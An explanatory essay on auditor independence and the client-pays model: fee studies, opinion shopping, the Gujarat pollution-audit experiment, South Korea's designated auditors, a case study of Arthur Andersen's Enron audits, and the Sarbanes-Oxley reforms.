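*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* found that financially stressed manufacturers paying higher audit fees were more likely, not less, to receive a going-concern opinion. It found no link for non-audit fees. A company close to failure needs more audit work, and the auditor may also charge for the risk of a lawsuit, so the company's condition raises both the fee and the chance of a going-concern opinion.

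Other studies do link fees to leniency. Basioudis, Papakonstantinou and Geiger (2008) found that financially stressed British companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to receive a going-concern opinion, while those with high audit fees were more likely to receive one. Rice and Weber's finding on non-audit fees and undisclosed control weaknesses, described earlier, also suggests leniency.

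The companies' accounts also provide some evidence. Researchers using fee disclosures from the first half of 2001 found that US companies buying more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, though no more likely to hit other profit targets. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, which are non-cash gains and losses that a statistical model can't explain. Large ones can indicate that managers have adjusted the profit. Among smaller audit firms, clients had larger unexplained accruals when the firm depended more on their fees, but this was true only before the reforms of 2002.

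### What a fee correlation can't show

Companies that pay their auditors high consulting fees might get fewer warnings because they are healthier, not because the auditors are biased. A healthy company that is buying competitors and opening factories needs a lot of tax and consulting advice, and it also deserves fewer warnings than a company that is running out of cash. Researchers adjust for profits, debts and size, but auditors know things about their clients that aren't in the researchers' data.

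The lack of a link is also hard to interpret. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern opinions and discretionary accruals are too crude to detect a real effect. The highest-paying clients are large companies, which almost never receive going-concern opinions. An auditor could please such a client by accepting an optimistic inventory value, and the opinion would be clean either way.

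A more basic problem is that every company in these studies pays its auditor, so the studies can compare large fees with small ones but not payment by the client with payment by someone else. Suppose 60 of every 100 struggling companies deserve a warning, and auditors issue only 40 of those warnings, whether the client pays $200,000 or $2 million. A study would find no link between fees and warnings, even though a third of the deserved warnings were missing.

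A few credit rating agencies charge investors instead of the companies they rate, which allows a comparison that auditing lacks. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who ran the Indian experiment, cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings the same companies received from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that payment can matter even when studies of auditors' fees find no effect, though a credit rating is a different product from an audit.

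### Do companies leave auditors who criticize them?

*Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that US companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion than after a clean one, but that those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next time than those that didn't. Later US studies found much the same, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile. At the time of the 1982 study, a company could still publish a qualified opinion without making its annual report useless.

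Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data to argue that researchers had wrongly compared companies' audit opinions before and after a switch of auditor, when they should have compared the new auditor's opinion with the one the old auditor would have given. Suppose 100 companies received clean opinions last year, have since run into trouble, and all change auditors. If the new auditors give 40 of them a warning, the number of warnings has risen from zero to 40, and switching appears to have made things worse for the companies. But if the old auditors would have given 60 warnings, switching has reduced the number by 20.

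Nobody can observe the opinion that the old auditor would have given. Lennox therefore estimated it, in four steps:

1. Collect data on companies that kept their auditor as well as companies that replaced it, including each company's current opinion, its previous opinion and its finances.
2. Estimate how these factors affect the chance of a negative opinion, allowing new auditors to react to them differently from existing ones.
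3. Calculate this chance twice for every company, once as if it had kept its auditor and once as if it had replaced it. One of the two always describes the choice the company didn't make.
4. Subtract the second chance from the first, and test whether companies with a larger difference were more likely to dismiss their auditor.

The quantity in the last step is

*S* = *P*(negative opinion if the company keeps its auditor) − *P*(negative opinion if it replaces the auditor).

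If the electric-bicycle maker has a 60 percent chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 40 percent chance from a new one, *S* is 20 percentage points, and a company that shops for opinions will switch. If the chances are 30 and 45 percent, *S* is minus 15 points, and such a company will keep its present auditor. Keeping a lenient auditor can therefore also be opinion shopping, and a study that looks only at companies that switched will miss it.

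Lennox found that *S* was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes in Britain. Shopping should be harder in the US, where a company has to announce a change of auditor and any disagreements. Lennox therefore repeated the test on American companies in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002). The data for 1996 to 1998 covered 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. Lennox left out resignations because the company doesn't decide those.

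The American companies also shopped for opinions. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of the dismissals, or about 140. That is few compared with more than 19,000 decisions, but a company can influence its auditor without dismissing it, because an auditor who expects to be replaced may give in first. The companies mostly wanted to avoid going-concern warnings. Lennox's data contained only 11 qualified opinions, 13 disclaimers and no adverse opinions.

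Dismissals that looked like opinion shopping happened later in the reporting period than other dismissals. Companies may have waited until they could tell what opinion their auditor would give, or spent longer looking for a compliant replacement. They may also have wanted to give the new auditor less time to find problems.

Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals than of others. When a committee did disapprove, its independent members were more likely to leave afterward. They may have resigned in protest, or management may have pushed them out. Either way, the company lost people who had objected, which is a bad sign for a system that relies on the audit committee to protect the auditor.

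Lennox's method depends on how well the model predicts opinions. Its predictions of what new auditors would do are based on companies that switched, and these may differ from the rest in ways the data don't show. For example, some might already have found a new lender, which would make their new auditors look lenient. The method also can't distinguish a company that justifiably leaves an overly cautious auditor from one that wants an auditor who will overlook a real problem.

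Still, researchers have used the method elsewhere with similar results. According to Compliance Week, a study of more than 11,000 distressed US companies found that opinion shopping continued between 2004 and 2012, after the post-Enron reforms. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain succeeded in opinion shopping by changing audit firms, but not by changing partners within a firm. Earlier research had found that changing partners worked in China.

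### The cost of a reputation for criticism

An auditor who criticizes one client may also put off others. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied this using adverse opinions on internal control, which are common enough to count. They followed local offices of US audit firms from 2004 to 2016 and measured the clients and fees each office gained or lost in the year after it issued such opinions. They left out clients that received an adverse opinion and then changed auditors, so any remaining loss had to come from companies the office hadn't criticized, including potential clients that never hired it.

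For each additional adverse opinion an office issued, its number of clients grew 2.2 percentage points less over the next year, and its fees grew 6.1 points less. After one adverse opinion, an average office of about 13 clients would therefore have roughly a third of a client fewer than it otherwise would have, and an office that billed $10 million a year would bill about $610,000 less. The effect was smaller in the second year and had disappeared by the third. It was stronger when the criticized client was large or the control problems were severe, as one would expect if other managers had noticed the opinion. The version that Cowle and Rowe published in 2022 reports the same pattern.

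After an office issued adverse opinions, its remaining clients had fewer misstatements and a lower estimated risk of manipulated accounts. Clients that left despite having clean control opinions tended to move to offices that issued fewer adverse ones. A strict office may therefore end up with safer clients and fewer lawsuits, which would partly offset the lost fees. Investors are worse off, because the companies that most need a strict auditor avoid one.

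These results don't prove that managers were avoiding strict auditors. An office that has just discovered several weak clients might turn away risky new ones, which would also reduce its growth and improve its mix of clients. Cowle and Rowe allowed for the year, the city and many features of the clients, but their data don't show whether clients rejected the office or the office rejected them.

The partner who signs an adverse opinion can suffer as well. In *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025) found that such partners were significantly more likely to be moved to other clients the following year, and that their new assignments brought in lower fees and were less prestigious. In an earlier version of the research, described by Thomson Reuters, the consequences were greatest when the opinion was likely to be more subjective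 and when the client was more important. The researchers thought it unlikely that these partners had done worse audits.

A partner's career can therefore depend on a client that is a tiny part of the firm's business. DeAngelo's argument that a big firm has more to lose from a scandal offers little reassurance if the partner deciding whether to issue a negative opinion mostly worries about next year's assignments.

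### Who really chooses the auditor?

Shareholders formally appoint the auditor in Britain, but they seem to gain little influence from this. In 2013 the UK's Competition Commission provisionally found that auditors often focused on the needs of senior managers, because managers had the main say in whether to keep them, according to the Journal of Accountancy. International Accounting Bulletin reported that shareholders played very little part in appointments. The commission noted that managers, unlike shareholders in general, sometimes had an incentive to present the accounts too favorably.

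The commission also found that companies were reluctant to change auditors because they valued continuity, had trouble comparing audit firms and faced significant switching costs. This gives an auditor some protection, since a threat to leave is less convincing if leaving is expensive. But the protection is weakest when a negative opinion would cost the company more than changing auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

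The best evidence on changing the client-pays arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court order had required factories with a high potential to pollute to get an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the regulator.

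As safeguards, auditors already had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

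The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
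- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced checks at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

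Under the old system, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, while the engineers' readings showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made a factory look compliant but unremarkable.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
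|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |

The last row compares the auditors' reports with the engineers' checks. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though the particulate readings show that some auditors were still making up convenient numbers.

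Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, in case better auditors had joined the new system while worse ones stayed in the old one. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. This is strong evidence that incentives, and not just the honesty or skill of particular auditors, caused the false reports.

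### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories) lower at the factories in the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

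The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The worst polluters had cut their emissions, but not by enough to comply. This makes sense because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered a closure, cut off utilities or warned of closure in over 70 percent of the cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of those just above it.

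A few factories with extremely high readings also account for part of the average reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argued that the high readings were genuine because those factories also had bad results on other occasions.

### How much was due to payment?

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and added accuracy pay a year later. It also paid auditors almost twice the usual fee. The 80 percent reduction therefore can't be attributed to ending payment by the client alone.

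There is some evidence on two separate parts of the new system, checking accuracy and rewarding it, though none of it comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after one of their factories received an unexpected check.

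Duflo and colleagues argue that central payment, assignment by the regulator and checks on the readings work better together. If a central fund pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, an auditor can attract business by being lenient. If a regulator assigns the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the fee and skip the work, or take a bribe. Checks would help less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor.

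The new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the results could fade over time if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

A financial audit is also much harder to check than a reading from a factory chimney, which a second team with the same equipment should be able to match closely. Two competent accountants can disagree about what unsold lawnmowers will sell for next summer. If a regulator paid financial auditors according to whether a second team agreed with them, the auditors might learn to predict the second team's answer instead of using their own judgment.

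### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea has changed who appoints auditors, but companies still pay them. Its regulator has long been able to impose an auditor on companies with problems such as past accounting violations. After a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, a law that took effect in 2018 extended the practice to ordinary companies. Listed companies and some large unlisted ones choose their auditor for six years, and the regulator then designates one for the next three. The first designations under this cycle covered financial years beginning in 2020.

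In the regulator's figures, designated auditors have generally given clean opinions less often than auditors chosen by the companies. Much of this gap is probably due to differences between the companies, since the regulator originally designated auditors mainly where it expected trouble. The gap shrank as ordinary companies entered the scheme.

Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, studied the older scheme and found smaller discretionary accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their own. This suggests that the designated auditors allowed less adjustment of profits. But the companies with designated auditors also knew the regulator was watching them, so their managers might have adjusted profits less whoever did the audit.

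It is still unclear whether the six-and-three-year cycle has improved audits. In June 2023 South Korea's Financial Services Commission decided to keep it for the time being, partly because the first group of companies had only just finished their three years and there was too little data to judge.

Audit fees rose steeply after the reform, and companies complained that a designated auditor has little reason to keep its fee down when the client can't go elsewhere. The same reform introduced standard hours for audits and extended the auditing of internal controls, so designation caused only part of the increase. In Gujarat, the fixed fee kept assigned auditors from raising their prices. A regulator that assigns auditors without controlling their fees may transfer bargaining power from the company to the auditor.

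### The case for letting the client pay

Defenders of client payment argue that auditors need a good reputation, that competition keeps audits cheap and efficient, and that auditors who stay with a client understand its business.

Reputation has some value even in a corrupt market. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, and they think reputation should work better in a concentrated market like financial auditing. But while investors may value an auditor with a reputation for finding control weaknesses, the managers who influence the auditor's appointment apparently prefer one who doesn't find them. The losses that Cowle and Rowe found suggest that the managers' preference matters more, at least in the short run.

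Competition between auditors lowers the price of an audit, but it also gives a company more chances to find an auditor who will agree with it. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* uses Lennox's method and finds that companies succeed in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where competition is strong. Competition would probably be much more helpful if investors chose the auditor.

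Knowledge of the client is the best of the three arguments. A new auditor is still learning the client's books and can miss problems that its predecessor would have spotted. Randomly assigning a different auditor every year would waste much of this knowledge. But an auditor can stay for several years even if the client can't dismiss it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this reason, and South Korea's assignments last three years.

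Other proposals would change who pays the auditor. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen has suggested that companies buy insurance that compensates investors for losses from misstated accounts, and that the insurer hire and pay the auditor. An insurer liable for those losses would want the auditor to find problems. It might also refuse to insure risky companies, or fight investors' claims afterward.

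A smaller reform is to make the client pay before it knows the outcome. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit-rating agencies that required payment up front. This stops a company from withholding the fee when it dislikes a rating, but the company can still choose another agency next time. Likewise, fixing an auditor's fee in advance doesn't stop the client from hiring a different auditor next time.

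Korea's approach seems a more promising model for financial auditing than moving all fees into a central fund, because there is clearer evidence that the client's power to dismiss auditors affects their opinions than that the source of their fees does. A regulator could test this by randomly assigning auditors to some companies for three years at a fixed fee, with half of those companies paying the auditor directly and a central fund paying for the other half. A second team could then re-examine a sample of audits from both groups and from companies that still chose their own auditors. Comparing the results could separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying it, which neither Gujarat nor South Korea has done.

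## Why did Arthur Andersen give Enron clean opinions?

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, gave Enron clean opinions on its accounts for 1997 to 2000, and Enron later had to correct the accounts for all four years. Enron was a Houston energy company and, by reported revenue, the seventh-largest company in the United States. It may well have withheld information from Andersen about one important partnership. But Andersen had advised on the accounting for most of the other partnerships, and some Andersen partners had doubts that they didn't share with Enron's audit committee.

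Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) wrote the most detailed early account, *Report of Investigation*, for Enron's board two months after the company went bankrupt. Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke, but Winokur had been a director throughout, and the board had an obvious motive to blame its auditor. The three couldn't force anyone to testify. Andersen let them see only some of its working papers and didn't let them interview the staff who knew the facts.

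### How can a partnership hide debt and losses?

Suppose a company that already owes $400 million wants to buy a $100 million power plant. If it borrows the whole price, its balance sheet will show $500 million of debt. It could instead set up a partnership that borrows $97 million from a bank, raises $3 million from an outside investor and buys the plant. The company would guarantee the bank loan. If it could leave the partnership out of its accounts, its balance sheet would still show $400 million of debt, although it would have to repay the bank if the plant failed.

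Accountants call such a vehicle a special purpose entity, and many have ordinary uses, such as raising money against a bank's credit-card loans. In the late 1990s, a US company could leave one out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it, had put in at least 3 percent of its capital and kept that money at risk. At a hearing recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *The Enron Collapse* (2001), Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, said the minimum existed because lenders would often have been happy to provide all of the money, leaving no independent investor with a stake in the entity.

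A partnership can also hide a loss. Suppose the company owns $100 million of internet shares, and the partnership promises to make up any fall in their value. The partnership's only asset is $50 million of the company's own stock, which the company gave it. If the internet shares fall to $60 million, the company loses $40 million but records a $40 million claim on the partnership, so its reported profit doesn't change. Whether the partnership can pay depends on the company's own share price:

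| | Company's stock keeps its value | Company's stock halves |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership owes the company | $40 million | $40 million |
| Partnership's assets | $50 million | $25 million |
| Loss the company can no longer hide | None | $15 million |

In a real hedge, an outsider takes on the risk for a fee. Here the company's shareholders bear the loss in both columns, because the partnership pays with the company's own stock.

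### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. Four years later Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a bigger partnership, and agreed to buy CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless Enron found a new partner, it would have to put JEDI's debt on its balance sheet.

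Enron's finance staff created a partner called Chewco, run by Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Barclays lent Chewco $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI advanced another $132 million. The remaining $11.5 million was supposed to be the independent 3 percent, but Enron couldn't find an outside investor. Kopper and a friend put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million.

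The paperwork for the $11.4 million called the interest "yield" so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment. According to Powers and colleagues, this wasn't unusual at the time. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI provided. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital. Enron should have included both Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from 1997.

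### LJM and the Raptors

In 1999 Enron's board allowed Fastow to run two more partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron, so Enron's employees sometimes had to negotiate against their own boss. Late that year, Enron sold the partnerships its interests in seven assets shortly before the end of a quarter, and later bought five of them back. The partnerships made money every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value, which makes the deals look more like loans than sales.

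Enron also used LJM1 to "hedge" its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, much as the company in the second example did. The entity that promised to cover any losses held mostly Enron stock. Enron recorded $95 million of after-tax income from the arrangement in 1999. It later conceded that this entity, like Chewco, had failed the 3 percent test.

In 2000 and 2001 Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale through four entities called the Raptors, with LJM2 as the outside investor. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million pre-tax profit. Then Enron's stock and its investments fell at the same time, and two of the Raptors could no longer pay what they owed. In March 2001 Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million, which it avoided by giving the Raptors contracts for over $800 million of its own stock just before the quarter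 ended.

Enron had also given the Raptors stock in exchange for IOUs, which it counted as if shareholders had already paid in cash. Herdman told the House hearing that about $170 million of this error arose in 2000 and $830 million in 2001.

### When could Andersen have refused a clean opinion?

Andersen's first chance to withhold a clean opinion came with Enron's 1997 accounts. It reportedly proposed corrections of about $51 million, and when Enron refused to make them, Andersen waived them as immaterial. The corrections were almost half of the $105 million net income Enron reported that year. Andersen argued that 1997 had been an unusually bad year and that it was fairer to compare the corrections with a normal year's profit. They would have been about 7 percent of the $703 million net income Enron reported for 1998.

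Auditors do sometimes allow for an unusual year. But an investor deciding whether to buy Enron's shares in 1998 would surely have wanted to know that its auditor disputed nearly half of its latest profit. A qualified opinion would have revealed this. But the SEC would have refused accounts with a qualified opinion, so the threat of one would more likely have made Enron correct its accounts.

Andersen had made a similar concession at Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. According to the SEC, Andersen calculated in 1993 that correcting the company's misstatements would reduce its profit before special items by 12 percent. Management wouldn't correct them, and Andersen gave a clean opinion. In June 2001 the firm paid a $7 million penalty to settle SEC charges over its opinions for 1992 to 1996, when Waste Management overstated its pre-tax profit by more than $1 billion. Andersen neither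 admitted nor denied the charges. It had given its last opinion on Enron about four months before the settlement, but it had already known for years by then that the SEC was investigating.

Enron was a valuable client that paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, according to testimony in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-724* by C. E. Andrews, Andersen's global head of auditing. The audit cost $25 million and other work $27 million. Andrews described most of the other work as tax, audit-related services and tasks that only an auditor can do, and said $13.3 million was for consulting. In the House transcript, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, puts the total at $59 million, but this must be a mistake because he also gives $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

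In February 2001, before Andersen signed its opinion on the 2000 accounts, a group of its partners met and decided to keep Enron as a client. An internal e-mail about the meeting mentioned possible fees of $100 million. CNN Money (2002) called the money a primary consideration. That may be too strong, because the partners discussed the figure when considering whether such large fees would make Andersen look less independent. They concluded that the kind of work mattered more than the amount of the fees. Still, leaving that question to people whose firm would receive the fees was risky.

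The same e-mail suggests that Andersen had concerns about how Enron disclosed its dealings with Fastow's partnerships. A week later, the partner in charge of the audit told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had checked whether these disclosures were adequate and would give a clean opinion. According to Powers and colleagues, he didn't pass on the partners' reservations.

Carl Bass, who belonged to a group of Andersen specialists that advised audit partners on difficult questions, the Professional Standards Group, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen documents that congressional investigators released in 2002 show that the Enron audit team went ahead despite some of his objections. In March 2001, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts. This suggests that a client may be able to influence its auditor without threatening to hire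 another one.

If Andersen had rejected the Raptors in the 2000 accounts, a qualified opinion would hardly have been enough, because the Raptors supplied over 80 percent of the pre-tax profit for half the year. An adverse opinion would have been more appropriate, though here too the threat of one might well have made Enron correct its accounts.

### How Enron and Andersen collapsed

In September 2001 Andersen made Enron reverse its treatment of the IOUs, and Enron closed the Raptors. On October 16 Enron issued a press release announcing a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Andersen later said that it had opposed the release's message (Andersen 2002). The SEC asked Enron for information on October 17, and Enron replaced Fastow on October 24.

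On November 8 Enron announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997, mainly because of Chewco and LJM1. It told investors to stop relying on the accounts for 1997 to 2000 and on Andersen's reports on them. The corrections for Chewco and LJM1 alone were:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Debt left out at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
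| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

These corrections removed about 19 percent of the profit Enron had reported over the four years. The table doesn't include the corrections Andersen had waived or the profits from the Raptors. Enron also revealed that Fastow had received more than $30 million from the LJM partnerships. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2, less than ten months after Andersen gave it a clean opinion with no going-concern warning.

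Andersen destroyed many of its Enron papers. In October, one of its lawyers suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's policy on which documents to keep and which to discard, although her notes show that she thought an SEC investigation highly probable. On October 23 David Duncan, who led the audit, told his team to follow it. The shredding continued until November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

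After plea negotiations with the Justice Department broke down, prosecutors charged Andersen with one count of obstruction of justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August.

### What did the Supreme Court decide?

The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction on May 31, 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold or destroy documents needed for an official proceeding. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The justices ruled that the jury had to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong and that its persuasion was connected to a particular proceeding it could foresee. The judge hadn't made either requirement clear.

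A company can lawfully tell its staff to follow an ordinary document policy, even if one purpose of the policy is to keep papers from outsiders. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that it was "striking how little culpability the [jury] instructions required" (eDiscovery Law, *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005).

Legal experts cited by The New York Times said the ruling did not settle whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. A properly instructed jury might have convicted or acquitted the firm. Later that year, when little of Andersen remained, the government decided not to retry it.

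Prosecutors charged Andersen over its handling of documents, not the quality of its audits, so neither the conviction nor its reversal settled whether it should have given Enron clean opinions.

### Did Enron deceive its auditor?

Andersen's main defense was that Enron had withheld information about Chewco. Andrews told the Senate hearing that the larger of the two entities behind the restatement accounted for 80 percent of it, and that Enron appeared not to have given the auditors important information about that entity. The 80 percent figure is right, since Chewco accounts for $405 million of the $508 million reduction in net income. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that an internal Andersen memo from November 2001 also described Enron executives as withholding several important documents for four years.

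Berardino told the House committee that one part of Enron had shown the auditors that a bank had put in the 3 percent, while another part had arranged the cash security that stopped the bank's money from counting toward the test. He said he didn't know whether Enron had deliberately hidden the security. Andersen had notified Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts but hadn't concluded that anyone had broken the law.

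Powers and colleagues couldn't confirm or disprove this account, but they found that Andersen knew in 1997 about a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco and had traced it to JEDI's records. Part of that payment became the cash security, which Andersen might have discovered by asking what Chewco did with the money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, Andersen dismissed the whole investigation as self-serving and claimed that the investigators had turned down its offers of information.

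Even if Enron did hide the cash, that explains only Andersen's error on Chewco. Andersen admitted that it had misjudged LJM1 without being deceived, and Berardino called that misjudgment an honest error. The 80 percent figure also leaves out the Raptors, which Andersen had helped structure, charging more than $1 million for the work.

### Were the accounting rules to blame?

The 3 percent rule allowed a company to keep nearly all the risk of a partnership and still leave the partnership's debt out of its accounts. Berardino told the House committee that Andersen had long wanted companies to include in their accounts any entity whose risks and rewards they kept, but had lost that debate within the profession.

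A stricter rule would have made Enron's arrangements much harder to set up. But Chewco and the LJM1 entity failed even the lenient rule, and Powers and colleagues thought much of the accounting for the Raptors was probably wrong too. The weak rules explain why Enron tried to move so much debt off its balance sheet with so little outside money, but not why Andersen approved entities that broke them.

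### Did the fees matter?

Bass's removal makes it hard to blame the clean opinions on ignorance alone. Andersen had people who could recognize the problems, but it let the partners who dealt with Enron overrule them. Those partners may have thought Bass was wrong. Accounting specialists can be too cautious, and someone has to make the final decision. But after Andersen removed Bass because Enron complained, the remaining specialists had less reason to be frank.

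Andrews and Berardino both denied that the fees had compromised Andersen's independence. Representative Richard Baker, who chaired the House hearing, also doubted it, reasoning that an auditor in the field gains nothing directly from a big contract with the firm. Enron's fees were well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office, and losing it would probably have damaged Duncan's career. Earlier research on audit offices had not found that they were generally lenient toward large clients, but Enron was an extreme case.

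Consulting may not have been the main problem, since Andersen stood to lose $25 million a year in audit fees alone by refusing a clean opinion. But Andersen had also billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, and an auditor that rejects a transaction it advised on has to admit that its own advice was bad. When a congressman asked Herdman whether a firm could help set up a partnership and then audit the arrangement, Herdman said he didn't think anything prohibited it, but he doubted that auditors set up partnerships.

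Andersen became much stricter in the autumn of 2001. It made Enron reverse the error over the IOUs, objected to the press release and agreed that Chewco belonged in the accounts. By then Enron's share price had fallen sharply, and reporters and the SEC were asking questions, so keeping quiet had become far riskier for Andersen. The theory of auditor incentives predicts this change, though Andersen also had facts about Chewco that it may not have had before.

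Andersen probably gave Enron clean opinions for several reasons. It may have approved Chewco because it was deceived, and LJM1 by mistake. Its approval of the Raptors and its waiving of corrections look more like decisions not to confront a valuable client, but one case can't show how much its fees contributed.

### Was Andersen worse than its rivals?

In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, Eisenberg and Macey (2004) used data on about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001 to test whether Andersen's clients had to restate their accounts more often than other companies. After controlling for client size, region, industry and year, they found no evidence that Andersen had performed significantly differently from the other big audit firms.

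If Andersen was typical, closing it removed a competitor without fixing what had gone wrong at Enron. But restatements include only the errors that somebody finds. They are also uncommon, so a study of this size could miss a modest difference between firms. And a firm with an average record across hundreds of clients can still be much too lenient with one very important client.

Researchers also disagree about whether Andersen's disgrace hurt its other clients. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found in 2002 that these companies' share prices fell in the days after Andersen admitted destroying documents, and that the shares of companies audited by its Houston office fell more, which suggests that investors had lost confidence in Andersen's audits. *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* argues that other news could explain the losses. The stock market was falling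 in the same week, and many of the Houston clients were energy companies, whose shares could have fallen whoever audited them.

Clients left Andersen in large numbers in the spring of 2002, before the jury reached its verdict. This is consistent with DeAngelo's theory, which predicts that an auditor who loses its reputation will lose clients. But the March indictment also gave even satisfied clients good reason to find another auditor, because they had to worry that a conviction would stop Andersen from signing their accounts.

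## What did the independence rules after Enron change?

After Enron, Congress restricted what auditors could sell to their clients, gave audit committees the job of hiring auditors, and created a regulator to inspect auditors' work. The company still pays the auditor. In 2002 and 2003, auditors warned about a larger share of the companies that went on to fail, but by 2006 that share had fallen back to its old level, even though the new rules were still in force.

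Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few days after the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

### Limits on consulting work

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans an auditor from selling certain services to a public company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, running the internal audit and doing management's work. An auditor that provided these services would be checking its own work. The ban also makes each client less valuable to the auditor, so the auditor has less to lose by disagreeing with the client.

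Auditors can still give tax advice to the companies they audit if the audit committee approves it in advance. Andersen said most of its non-audit work for Enron was tax advice or closely tied to the audit, so it might have kept much of that income under the ban. The ban wouldn't have affected its audit fee.

Some evidence supports allowing auditors to do tax work. In 2008, the accounting researcher Dahlia Robinson found that among companies that filed for bankruptcy, those that paid their auditor more for tax services were more likely to have received a going-concern warning. An auditor who prepares a company's tax returns may learn things about its finances that help with the audit.

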